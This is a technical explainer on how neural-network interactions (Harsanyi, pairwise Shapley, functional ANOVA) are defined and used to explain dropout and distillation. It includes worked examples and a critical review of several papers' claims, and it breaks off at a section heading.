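# Explaining dropout, distillation and other training techniques through input interactions

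## What an interaction is, and what an explanation by interactions claims

In the study of neural networks, an interaction is the part of a network's output that depends on several inputs being present together. For example, "green hand" is an old idiom for a novice, but neither word alone points to inexperience. If a language model completes a sentence about a green hand with "beginner", some of its confidence depends on the pair, and that share disappears when either word is missing. Statisticians have split functions into single and joint effects since the 1940s. Game theorists developed their own version in the 1950s and 1960s to calculate how much of a coalition's winnings came from cooperation.

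Training a network means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. A network can fit those examples too closely, learning accidental patterns that do not recur in new data, which is called over-fitting. Many techniques reduce over-fitting or otherwise improve a network, but nobody has settled why several of them work. One line of research tries to explain them through interactions. Much of it comes from a group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group's *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) counts more than fifteen papers in three years. A separate strand starts from statistics, and *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) gives an account of dropout that uses no game theory. The two strands define "interaction" differently,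 so the definitions come first.

### Masking and the Harsanyi interaction

To find out what inputs do jointly, a researcher has to remove some of them. A network needs a value for every input, so researchers usually mask the unwanted ones by replacing them with a fixed neutral value, called the baseline. An input variable is whatever unit the researcher chooses to keep or mask, such as a word, a patch of an image, or an activation (the number that a hidden unit inside the network passes on). *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the average pixel value as the baseline for image pixels and zero for hidden activations. For words, the baseline is often a special mask token. Changing the baseline generally changes the interactions.

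The output also has to be a single number. For a classifier, Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that answer. Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ input variables, and $v(S)$ is the output when the variables in $S$ keep their real values and the others take their baseline values.

A small function can stand in for the network throughout:

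$$f = 2a + 3ab + 4abc$$

Every input equals 1 and every baseline equals 0, so masking a variable deletes each term that contains it.

The Harsanyi interaction, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963 in a paper on bargaining, is what remains of the output of a set $S$ after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. For any non-empty $S$,

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

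The alternating signs do the subtraction and correct for double counting. For the example there are eight ways to mask the input:

| Variables kept | Output | Harsanyi interaction of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (starting point) |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| a, c | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 9 | 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 |

The interactions are 2, 3 and 4, the coefficients of the formula. A real network has no short formula like this, so we have only the values in the middle column of the table. By definition, the interactions can be computed from those values alone.

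Many papers call this an AND interaction, because the effect appears only when every variable in the set is present. The interaction can be negative. If the output is 1 whenever $a$ or $b$ is present and 0 otherwise, then $a$ and $b$ each contribute 1 alone, but together they still give 1, so their interaction is −1. It is negative because the variables are redundant, and adding the second doesn't change the output.

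Exact computation requires one run of the network for each possible masking of the input. Ten words allow 1,024 maskings and thirty words allow more than a billion, so Ren and colleagues picked ten words from each sentence in their tests on language models.

### The pairwise Shapley interaction

The second definition looks only at pairs. Pick two variables $i$ and $j$, and leave unmasked some set $S$ of the other variables, the context. The joint effect of the pair in that context is what $i$ adds to the output when $j$ is present, minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is masked:

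$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If $i$ and $j$ simply add up, this is zero. The context order $m$ is the number of variables in $S$. Averaging $\Delta_{ij}$ over all contexts with $m$ variables gives $I^{(m)}_{ij}$, the strength of the pair at context order $m$. Averaging over every context order from 0 to $n-2$, with equal weight on each, gives the pairwise Shapley interaction:

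$$\bar I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} I^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

The pair $(a, b)$ in the example has only two contexts. With $c$ masked, the joint effect is (5 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 3. With $c$ present, it is (9 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 7. So the pair has strength 3 at context order 0 and 7 at context order 1, and the pairwise Shapley interaction is their average, 5.

The name comes from the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. The pairwise interaction equals the change in one variable's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the example, $a$ has a Shapley value of 2 when $b$ is always absent and 7 when $b$ is always present, a difference of 5 again.

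There is also a direct bridge from the first definition to this one. Ren and colleagues prove that the pairwise value is a weighted sum of Harsanyi interactions, over all sets that contain the pair:

$$\bar I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{|S|+1}\, I(S \cup \{i,j\}).$$

Here that gives 3 + 4/2 = 5. Half of the three-way effect counts towards the pair $(a, b)$, even though $a$ and $b$ produce none of it without $c$.

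### Two meanings of "order"

Papers in this field use "order" for two different quantities, which causes much confusion. Ren and colleagues define the order of an interaction as the number of variables in the interacting set, so the term $4abc$ has order 3. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), also from the Shanghai group, defines the order of a pairwise interaction as the number of other variables in its context. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) counts the pair itself as part of the context, so each order is two higher. "Order 2" can therefore mean a set of two variables, a pair measured alongside two others, or a pair measured with everything else masked. From here on, the size of an interaction is the number of variables in its set, and context order is the number of other variables left unmasked when a pair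 is measured.

The difference goes beyond bookkeeping. The joint effect of a pair in a context $S$ is a sum of Harsanyi interactions, one for each subset of the context:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T \cup \{i,j\}).$$

In the example, the 7 at context order 1 is the sum of the 3 from $ab$ and the 4 from $abc$. Adding context never removes the smaller sets from the sum. With a context of ten variables, the sum includes 1,024 interactions, one of which is the pair alone.

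Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this in *Technical Note*, the short paper that set out the split by context order. They call the value at a given context order a "mixture" and offer a purified version that keeps only sets of one exact size. For $(a, b)$ the purified values are 3 and 4, where the ordinary ones are 3 and 7. They also interpret a high context order as a sign of patterns that usually encode the global structure of an object, but the mixture alone does not support that interpretation. Suppose a network with 100 inputs computes only $3ab$. The pair $(a, b)$ then has strength 3 at every context order from 0 to 98. The high value at context order 98 would look like evidence of large-scale structure, but the network has none. A change in strength as the context grows, such as the step from 3 to 7, does carry information about larger sets.

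Two papers can report opposite results about the order of interactions and both be right if they define order differently. A paper's claim that a technique suppresses "high-order interactions" therefore needs checking against that paper's definition of order.

### The functional ANOVA effect

Statisticians came at the problem from the data. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant, plus an effect for each variable, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up. Nothing gets masked with a fixed value. Instead, the unwanted variables are averaged out over the data:

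$$f_S(x) = \int F(x)\, dP(x_{-S}) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x),$$

where $F$ is the whole function, $x_{-S}$ stands for the variables outside $S$, and $P$ is the probability distribution of the data. If the variables are statistically independent, the effects are uncorrelated with one another, and the variance of the output splits exactly into one share per set. Lengerich and colleagues use a version that also copes with dependent variables, by requiring each effect to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset. They call what survives a pure interaction effect: variance that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can.

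Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the example are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The average output is 2.25 and its variance is about 9.19. Single variables account for 75% of that variance, pairs for 22%, and the three-way effect for under 3%. Yet the three-way Harsanyi interaction was the largest, at 4 out of a total output of 9. The results differ because a product of variables with non-zero averages is partly predictable from each variable alone, and functional ANOVA assigns the predictable part to the smaller sets of variables.

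If each coin flip gives −1 or +1 instead and the formula stays the same, every variable averages zero. The interactions then no longer contribute to lower-order effects, and the variance splits as 4, 9 and 16. The three-way effect rises to 55% of the total, although only the data changed. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point about $X_1X_2$, which is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero.

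The two traditions are closer than they look from the numbers. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Harsanyi interaction and the functional ANOVA effect come from the same subtraction scheme, applied to different ways of removing a variable. Replacing the missing variables with a baseline gives Harsanyi interactions. Averaging over the data gives functional ANOVA effects, in one form that ignores the dependence between removed and kept variables and another that respects it. Results from one tradition are therefore relevant to the other, but they are not interchangeable, as the drop from the largest interaction to under 3% of the variance shows.

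### The matching property, and why it proves little about training

Harsanyi interactions have one feature that the papers return to again and again. Add up the interactions of all the sets that survive a given masking, and the total is exactly the network's output on that masked input:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

This is the matching property. In the example, keeping $a$ and $b$ leaves the interactions 2 and 3, which sum to 5. Keeping $a$ and $c$ leaves only the 2. The sum matches the model's output for all eight maskings.

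The proof takes a few lines. Put the definition of $I(T)$ into the sum and collect everything that multiplies the output $v(L)$ of one particular subset $L$ of $S$. If $k$ variables of $S$ lie outside $L$, the multiplier is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k,$$

because there are $\binom{k}{m}$ sets $T$ that contain $L$ and $m$ further variables, and their signs alternate with $m$. That is zero unless $k = 0$, in other words unless $L$ is $S$ itself. Every term cancels except $v(S)$. (The sum here runs over all subsets including the empty one, whose term is $v(\emptyset)$.) No other set of numbers does the job, since matching the outputs one set at a time, smallest first, fixes each interaction in turn. The pairwise Shapley values fail at it: the single effect of 2 plus the three pairwise values of 5, 2 and 2 makes 11, where the output is 9, because half of the three-way effect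 enters each of three pairs.

Several papers treat matching as a reason to trust the explanation. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) argues that agreement on all $2^n$ masked inputs demonstrates trustworthiness, and notes that earlier explanation methods lack this agreement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to justify treating interactions as the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic.

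The theorem does not support that claim, because its proof does not depend on the function being a network. If the middle column of the table above held eight random numbers, the interactions would reproduce them just as exactly. The property holds for a network before and after training, with or without dropout. Fumagalli and colleagues trace it to a general inversion theorem in combinatorics. The property means that $2^n$ outputs can be rewritten as $2^n$ other numbers without loss. This rewriting may well be useful, but because the property holds for every function, it cannot confirm an account of what training did to a particular network.

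Sparsity, by contrast, could have turned out false. An explanation by interactions is informative if a few interactions account for nearly all of the output and the rest are close to zero. Ren and colleagues tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, and counted an interaction as salient if it reached 5% of the strongest one in the same sentence. Of the 1,024 possible interactions per sentence, an average of about 29, 51 and 30 were salient in the three models, respectively.

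They also prove that interactions must be sparse under three conditions: interactions above some size are zero, the average output rises as more variables are unmasked, and the output does not fall too fast as variables are masked. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. Interactions were also fairly sparse in the remaining sentences, with averages between 43 and 80, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

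The same paper describes cases where sparsity fails. One is random noise in the output. The interaction of a set $S$ adds up $2^{|S|}$ noise terms, so for ten variables the noise variance grows about a thousandfold. Another is parity, where the output is +1 for an odd number of unmasked variables and −1 for an even number, which makes interactions of every size large. A long OR rule also produces many interactions. "The picture contains sky if any of these ten patches is blue" is a short rule, but it becomes 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, each equal to +1 or −1. So a count of interactions measures how simply a network can be described with AND rules, and a network with many interactions may still be simple to describe with other rules.

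### Two links, and what will count as prediction

Dropout sets each input or activation of a layer to zero with a fixed probability at every training step. Batch normalization rescales each activation using its mean and variance over the small batch of examples the network is processing. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher".

Explaining a training technique by interactions means claiming both that the technique changes interactions in a stated way and that this change causes the gain in performance. Lengerich and colleagues hold that dropout shrinks larger interactions more than smaller ones, and that networks generalize better because they then pick up fewer spurious large interactions. Zhang and colleagues hold that dropout weakens pairwise interactions and so reduces over-fitting. For distillation, Wang and colleagues claim that the student ends up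 with fewer salient interactions, and that methods which suppress more of the large ones produce better students.

The first link is easier to establish, sometimes by proof and otherwise by measuring interactions in networks with and without the technique. The second link is more open to doubt. Zhang and colleagues found stronger interactions on training images to which they had given wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. This ties interactions to over-fitting, but strong interactions could be a symptom of memorizing, in which case suppressing them might not reduce over-fitting. With distillation, the causation might even run backwards, since a student that has learned the task better for some unrelated reason may have sparser interactions as a result. An interaction penalty, a term added to the training loss that directly suppresses or encourages chosen interactions,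 comes closer to a real test because it acts on the supposed cause, although it also alters the weights in other ways.

An account might also be right about both links and still be of little help to anyone choosing how to train a network. An account therefore counts as predictive here if it can be used to work out in advance on which data or at which settings a technique will help, or which new loss will help. Finding that a trained network's interactions are weaker or sparser only describes the network, however careful the measurement.

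Lengerich and colleagues provide a case that meets the test on settings. If dropout suppresses interactions, the best dropout rate should fall when the data contain a real interaction among more variables, because dropout then suppresses something the network needs. They took a standard collection of newsgroup posts, added $k$ random features and created one extra class, which was correct whenever all $k$ features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as predicted, from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The test was favorable to the theory, which predicted only the direction of the change, and the researchers added the interaction themselves, but the prediction could still have failed.

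New loss functions are harder to judge as evidence for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each based an interaction penalty on their account, and a gain from such a penalty confirms a prediction. The confirmation is weak if the experimenters try many strengths and report the best, since almost any restraint on an over-fitting network helps at some strength. A sharper prediction is that a penalty should hurt when the task requires the interactions it suppresses. For example, a strong penalty on three-variable interactions ought to harm a network that has to learn $2a + 3ab + 4abc$. The same penalty ought to help if the true function is only $2a + 3ab$ and the network is trained on few examples with noisy labels.

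## Dropout as a stronger brake on larger interactions

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout in 2012 to prevent "complex co-adaptations", in which a hidden unit is useful only alongside several other specific units. Because any unit may be dropped at any training step, no unit can depend on specific others. This explanation is hard to confirm from a network's weights. As a counterpoint to it, Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, describe simple datasets where the correct output is the sum of the inputs, yet dropout training still produces negative weights.

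In *On Dropout, Overfitting, and Interaction Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of their account, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) look at the function the network computes instead of its weights. They argue that dropout suppresses an interaction more strongly when its variables are less likely to all survive, so it suppresses larger interactions most. They distinguish input dropout, which masks the network's inputs, from activation dropout, which masks hidden units. The same mathematics covers both, but with activation dropout the interacting variables are the units of a hidden layer rather than inputs such as words or pixels.

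### The survival rule

Dropout at rate $p$ keeps each variable in a training step with probability $1-p$, independently of the others. It therefore keeps all $k$ variables in a set with probability $(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.5$, this probability is 50% for one variable, 25% for two, 12.5% for three and 6.25% for four.

The effect on a function's average output follows from the matching property. The output on a masked input is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all the sets that survive whole, and each set $T$ survives with probability $(1-p)^{|T|}$. Averaging over masks $K$ therefore gives

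$$\mathbb{E}_K[v(K)] = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq N} (1-p)^{|T|}\, I(T).$$

In the running example $f = 2a + 3ab + 4abc$, with all inputs at 1 and $p = 0.5$, the three terms contribute on average 2 × 0.5 = 1, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. The three-way term goes from the largest to the smallest, and the average output falls from 9 to 2.25.

Lengerich and colleagues prove a version for functional ANOVA effects. If $F$ is the function, $X$ the input and $M$ the random mask of zeros and ones that multiplies it,

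$$\mathbb{E}_M[F(X \odot M) \mid X] = \sum_u \big[(1-p)^{|u|} f_u(X_u) + a_u(X_u)\big].$$

The extra term $a_u$ is what remains of an effect when the mask sets some of its variables to zero. Nothing remains of a product, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, but other effects can leave a nonzero value. According to the proof, $a_u$ averages zero over the data, which isn't quite right when the mask removes every variable in the set. For example, the effect $\cos(x)$ minus its mean, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, equals about 0.16 at $x = 0$, so masking adds a small constant. That shifts the average output but doesn't change the ranking by size.

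After each example, a network uses gradients to update its weights. A gradient is also a function of the input, so Lengerich and colleagues apply the theorem to it and call $(1-p)^k$ the effective learning rate of a $k$-variable interaction. Suppose a network has to learn the 4 in $4abc$ as a weight on the product $abc$. The gradient for that weight is the current error multiplied by $abc$, which is zero whenever the mask removes any of the three variables. At $p = 0.5$, this leaves the weight on $abc$ unchanged in seven out of eight steps on average, while the weight on $a$ alone can be updated in half of them.

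### Survival against the number of possible sets

Large interactions are less likely to survive dropout, but there are far more of them. With $N$ inputs there are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible sets of size $k$, and the network could learn an accidental pattern from any of them. In the abstract of the published paper, Lengerich and colleagues write that the fall in survival and the growth in the number of sets "effectively cancel", which would explain why large networks with dropout aren't overwhelmed by spurious large interactions.

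They do not cancel at ordinary dropout rates. With 25 inputs, the number in the authors' own simulations, and $p = 0.5$, the product of the two quantities looks like this:

| Size of set | Possible sets | Chance of surviving | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 4 | 12,650 | 0.0625 | 791 |
| 8 | 1,081,575 | 0.0039 | 4,225 |
| 12 | 5,200,300 | 0.00024 | 1,270 |

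Without dropout, the product peaks at sizes 12 and 13. Dropout makes the peak much lower and moves it to size 8, but the product there is still more than 300 times its value for single variables. Moving from size 1 to size 2 multiplies the product by $12(1-p)$, so it falls from the start only if $p$ is above 11/12, or about 92%. Few networks would learn anything at that dropout rate. The 2020 version does include the condition that the balance holds "provided strong regularization", but the published abstract omits it.

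The main claim still holds, because a set of eight loses more than a set of two at any dropout rate, which is all the first link requires. But dropout alone does not offset the rapid growth in the number of possible interactions. Something else must limit the sets of eight, and one candidate is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions early in training, which Lengerich and colleagues also discuss. The count is also crude, because it treats every set as a separate pattern that the network is equally likely to pick up.

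### Slower learning or a smaller effect

The theorem averages a fixed function's output over masks. During training, however, the network sees a masked input with the original label and can adapt to the masking. The 2020 version conflates these two cases. Its theorem is about the expected label given a masked input, but its proof calculates the average output of a fixed function. From this result, Lengerich and colleagues conclude that input dropout makes networks biased estimators, meaning that their predictions are systematically off and not just noisy.

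Work on missing data gives a different answer. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a network trained on masked inputs with squared error learns the average label among examples that share the visible features, provided it can tell a masked value from a real one. In *Knockout*, a method for handling missing inputs, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that masking does not change the best prediction for a complete input, and so does not shrink any interactions, if the masks are independent of the data and the fixed value that marks a missing input never occurs naturally. This result assumes a high-capacity network, one flexible enough to respond differently to every pattern of missing inputs.

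The running example shows how both results can be right. (The calculation is elementary and does not come from any of these papers.) Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent coin flips of −1 or +1, so that 0 can only mean "masked", and let the network be a weighted sum of products with one weight $w_S$ for each set $S$. If $\theta_S$ is the true coefficient, the average gradient step under squared error is proportional to

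$$(1-p)^{|S|}\,(\theta_S - w_S).$$

The factor described by Lengerich and colleagues does slow learning, but the weight stops changing only when $w_S$ equals $\theta_S$. At $p = 0.5$, the weight on $abc$ approaches 4 at an eighth of its speed without dropout, and reaches it given enough time. When the mask hides $c$, the three-way part of the label is positive as often as negative, so on average it doesn't change the weight.

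Shrinkage does appear when a mask looks like real data. If the coins take the values 0 and 1, a zero could be the coin's real value or a mask, and the best guess for a coin that shows zero is $p/(1+p)$, or one third at $p = 0.5$. A network that uses this guess learns a product of $k$ coins with its $k$-way Harsanyi interaction multiplied by $(1+p)^{-k}$. At $p = 0.5$, this leaves 67%, 44% and 30% of the interaction for one, two and three coins. Larger interactions still shrink more, but less steeply than in the theorem, which leaves 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

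So plain masking slows the learning of large interactions, and whether it also shrinks them in the end depends on the data, the network's capacity and how long training lasts. With few examples or a short run, slower learning may suppress them enough. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this makes early stopping more effective. The paper's general statement that input dropout causes bias is too strong.

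*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contains a related proof with the same gap. The proof fixes the number of surviving inputs instead of dropping each one at random. Measuring a pair at context order $m$ requires $m+2$ surviving inputs, so if half of 100 inputs survive, every context order above 48 disappears from the average output, while low context orders change only slightly. The proof again averages the outputs of a finished network. It also removes contexts rather than large interactions, and the network that computes only $3ab$ illustrates the difference. Later papers treat the matter as more settled than it is. For example, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists dropout's suppression of high-order interactions among theoretical findings without qualification.

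### What rescaling changes

The theorem also differs from everyday practice by leaving the surviving variables at their original size. Dalhousie University's *M38*, a course page on dropout, explains that most modern software divides them by $1-p$ during training so that nothing needs adjusting afterwards. *Dropout Universality* (2026) calls this the standard convention. The division keeps the average of each activation the same whatever the dropout rate.

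For a pure product it also removes the average shrinkage. A product of $k$ variables survives with probability $(1-p)^k$, but when it survives it is $(1-p)^{-k}$ times its normal size, and the two factors cancel exactly. The noise remains. For a product of fixed size, the variance across masks is the square of that size multiplied by

$$(1-p)^{-k} - 1,$$

which at $p = 0.5$ equals 1, 3 and 7 for one, two and three variables. With all inputs at 1, the running example becomes:

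| Term | Value when it survives | Chance of surviving | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3ab | 12 | 1/4 | 3 | 27 |
| 4abc | 32 | 1/8 | 4 | 112 |

On average the function is untouched, but the three-way term is now by far the noisiest. A network trained with squared error pays for that noise, because the average loss is the squared error of the average output plus the variance. It can cut the cost by giving the noisy term a smaller weight. Returning to coins of −1 and +1 and one weight per product, training minimizes, for each set of size $k$,

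$$(\theta - w)^2 + w^2\big[(1-p)^{-k} - 1\big],$$

and the minimum is at $w = \theta(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.5$ the network learns the weights 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in place of 2, 3 and 4, and it keeps those weights when dropout is switched off for testing. These are the same three numbers that the fixed-function average gave.

This derivation is also not in the paper, but it partly supports the paper's conclusion. In this simple model, plain masking changes how fast an interaction grows but not its final value. With rescaling, the first steps from zero are equally large for interactions of every size, but the final values differ by the factor $(1-p)^k$. The claim of bias is therefore better supported for the rescaled dropout that people use than for the version in the theorem. Real networks share weights between many interactions, so the exact factor should not carry over, but the variance penalty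 will still tend to rise with interaction size. Similarly, Helmbold and Long found that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the weight decay penalty on large weights grows essentially linearly.

The original theorem does apply directly when dropout stays on after training, a common way to estimate a network's uncertainty, because the function is then fixed and only the masks vary. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of $k$ uncorrelated variables with values 0 and 1, using enough data for every network to learn its task confidently. With dropout at 0.25, the predictions for $k = 1$ barely changed, but those for $k = 4$ became uncertain. All four inputs survive together only 32% of the time. Anyone who took the spread of predictions as a measure of missing knowledge would have wrongly concluded that this network had not learned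 the rule well.

### Interactions in networks trained on noise

To test whether dropout weakens interactions in trained networks, Lengerich and colleagues used data with no real effects to learn. They generated 1,500 samples with 25 features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and drew the target at random, independently of the features, so any effect a network learned was spurious. They trained networks with three hidden layers to convergence at a range of dropout rates, repeating each setting from ten random starting points.

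Calculating functional ANOVA effects exactly for a trained network is impractical, so the researchers approximated them with decision trees. They fitted trees that split on a single variable to the network's output, then fitted trees of depth two to what was left over, then depth three. A tree of depth two can combine at most two variables, so the variance it adds counts as pairwise. The method is sensible, but it counts any single-variable effect that the first trees miss as an interaction.

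In networks with 32 units per layer, both kinds of dropout worked as the account predicts. As the rate rose, the variance of the network's output fell towards zero, and a growing share of what remained came from small sets. The change in shares is the more telling result. Almost any restraint on a network would reduce how much noise it fits, but it need not hit large interactions hardest. (Weight decay did so only modestly in the authors' own comparison.)

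With 128 units per layer, input dropout was as effective as before, but activation dropout had little effect on the shares until the rate reached 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues expected this, because activation dropout acts on interactions between hidden units, and a single hidden unit can combine several inputs. If one unit computes $abc$, masking other units in its layer doesn't affect that product. A wide layer also has room for several units that compute the same product. But dropout usually acts on hidden units, and modern layers are far wider than 128 units, so the evidence for the first link is weakest for the kind of dropout that matters most in practice.

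Arguably, activation dropout should be judged by interactions between hidden units, which the noise experiment did not measure, but these are harder to identify. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) compared sets of hidden units in a handwritten-digit classifier at different dropout rates, and had to track redundancy separately from set size. If two units always have the same value on real inputs, a large set can appear to matter when one unit already determines the output. A technique that encourages redundant units could therefore seem to create large interactions between them.

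Pure noise is also a limited test of the second link because every interaction in the experiment is harmful by construction, so suppressing interactions is the same as reducing over-fitting. On real data, a network may gain from dropout for reasons largely unrelated to hiding sets of variables. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) found that, in two-layer networks, masking only the backward pass, where gradients are calculated, almost matched full dropout.

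### Predicting the best dropout rate

If dropout suppresses interactions, people should use less of it where the true interactions matter and more where the network is likely to learn spurious ones. Lengerich and colleagues use this to explain two common practices. Higher rates in deeper layers make sense if early layers have to combine inputs and later ones mostly add up evidence. Lower rates in convolutional networks, which process images in small local patches, make sense because the architecture already prevents arbitrary combinations of distant pixels. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the practices were already established, so they aren't predictions.

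Earlier work had reported important two-way and three-way interactions in a dataset of bicycle hire in New York, as one would expect when demand depends on the hour and the day of the week together. The account therefore implies a low dropout rate, and the best rate was 0. Lengerich and colleagues write that this would be unexpected if dropout were a generic regularizer, one that reduces over-fitting of every kind. That seems wrong, because a generic regularizer would also be unnecessary on a large dataset, where over-fitting is less of a danger. They describe this dataset as large, and they also advise lower rates for large datasets.

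The newsgroups experiment, with its extra class that is correct only when all $k$ added features exceed 0.5, was a direct test. The reported best rate fell with each added feature, but the full results, as mean test accuracy and standard deviation over five runs, are less tidy:

| Added features | Rate 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
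| 2 | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |

Two of the three best dropout rates are ties. With two added features, 0.25 and 0.375 score the same, and with three, 0.125 and 0.25 also tie. Choosing the lower rate in each tie gives the reported sequence of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, while choosing the higher gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. In the last row, accuracy varies by only two points between no dropout and a rate of 0.5, and most differences between neighboring settings are about one standard deviation. The best rate probably falls after the first row, but the evidence that it falls further from two features to three is very weak.

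A bigger problem than noise is that changing $k$ also changes how much data is left for the ordinary 20-way task. All $k$ features exceed 0.5 with probability $2^{-k}$, so the extra class takes half of the documents when $k = 1$, a quarter when $k = 2$ and an eighth when $k = 3$. The ordinary task's share therefore grows from one half to seven eighths. By the paper's own advice, more data for that task should lower the best dropout rate, whatever the effect of the planted rule. The ordinary task also accounts for most of the score. When $k = 3$, applying the rule perfectly adds only 12.5 points of accuracy, so at least 28 of the 41 points came from sorting newsgroup posts.

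The planted rule is also not mainly a $k$-way interaction under functional ANOVA, the definition the paper uses. For three features, the rule's variance splits into seven equal parts: three for single features, three for pairs and one for all three together. The three-way effect is only 14% of the variance, so a network that learned just the single-feature and pairwise effects would account for most of it.

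The prediction could have failed, but its success does not distinguish the interaction account from the simpler view that dropout matters less when data are plentiful. A parity rule would distinguish them better. If the extra class were correct whenever an odd number of the $k$ features exceeded 0.5, it would cover half of the documents for every $k$, and all of its variance would belong to the $k$-way effect. But parity is notoriously hard for networks to learn, as Lengerich and colleagues mention, so the experiment would need enough documents for a network without dropout to learn the rule. Reporting accuracy on the extra class separately would then show whether accuracy starts to fall at a lower dropout rate for the three-feature rule than for the two-feature one.

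## Dropout as suppression of pairwise interactions, and the penalty built on it

Zhang and colleagues analyze dropout using pairs of variables instead of whole sets. They argue that dropout weakens the pairwise Shapley interaction, measure the weakening in trained image classifiers, and build an interaction penalty intended to serve the same purpose better. The variables are hidden units in the layer where dropout is applied, with a baseline of zero, and $v$ is the score that the layers above compute for the correct class.

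### What a pair loses when its context thins out

The proof keeps both members of a pair $i$ and $j$ and asks what dropout does to their context. Zhang and colleagues take the Harsanyi interactions that make up the pair's joint effect and group them by size. Let $J^{(q)}_{ij}$ be the average Harsanyi interaction of the sets that contain the pair and exactly $q$ other units. A context of $m$ units has $\binom{m}{q}$ subsets of size $q$, so the strength of the pair at context order $m$ is

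$$I^{(m)}_{ij} = \sum_{q=0}^{m} \binom{m}{q} J^{(q)}_{ij}.$$

If dropout leaves only $r$ of the $m$ context units, the same sum stops earlier and has smaller multipliers:

$$\sum_{q=0}^{r} \binom{r}{q} J^{(q)}_{ij}.$$

With a context of ten units, five of which survive, the losses look like this:

| Other units in the set | Sets in the full context | Sets left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
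| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| 5 | 252 | 1 | 0.4% |

The share left, averaged over the random number of survivors, is exactly $(1-p)^q$. This half of the proof therefore applies the survival rule of Lengerich and colleagues to the context only, and it is sound.

The other half is the claim that the total shrinks too, as it does in the running example $f = 2a + 3ab + 4abc$. The pair $(a, b)$ has a joint effect of 3 + 4 = 7 when $c$ is present, and 3 when dropout removes $c$. The total shrinks here only because 3 and 4 have the same sign.

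### When dropout strengthens a pair

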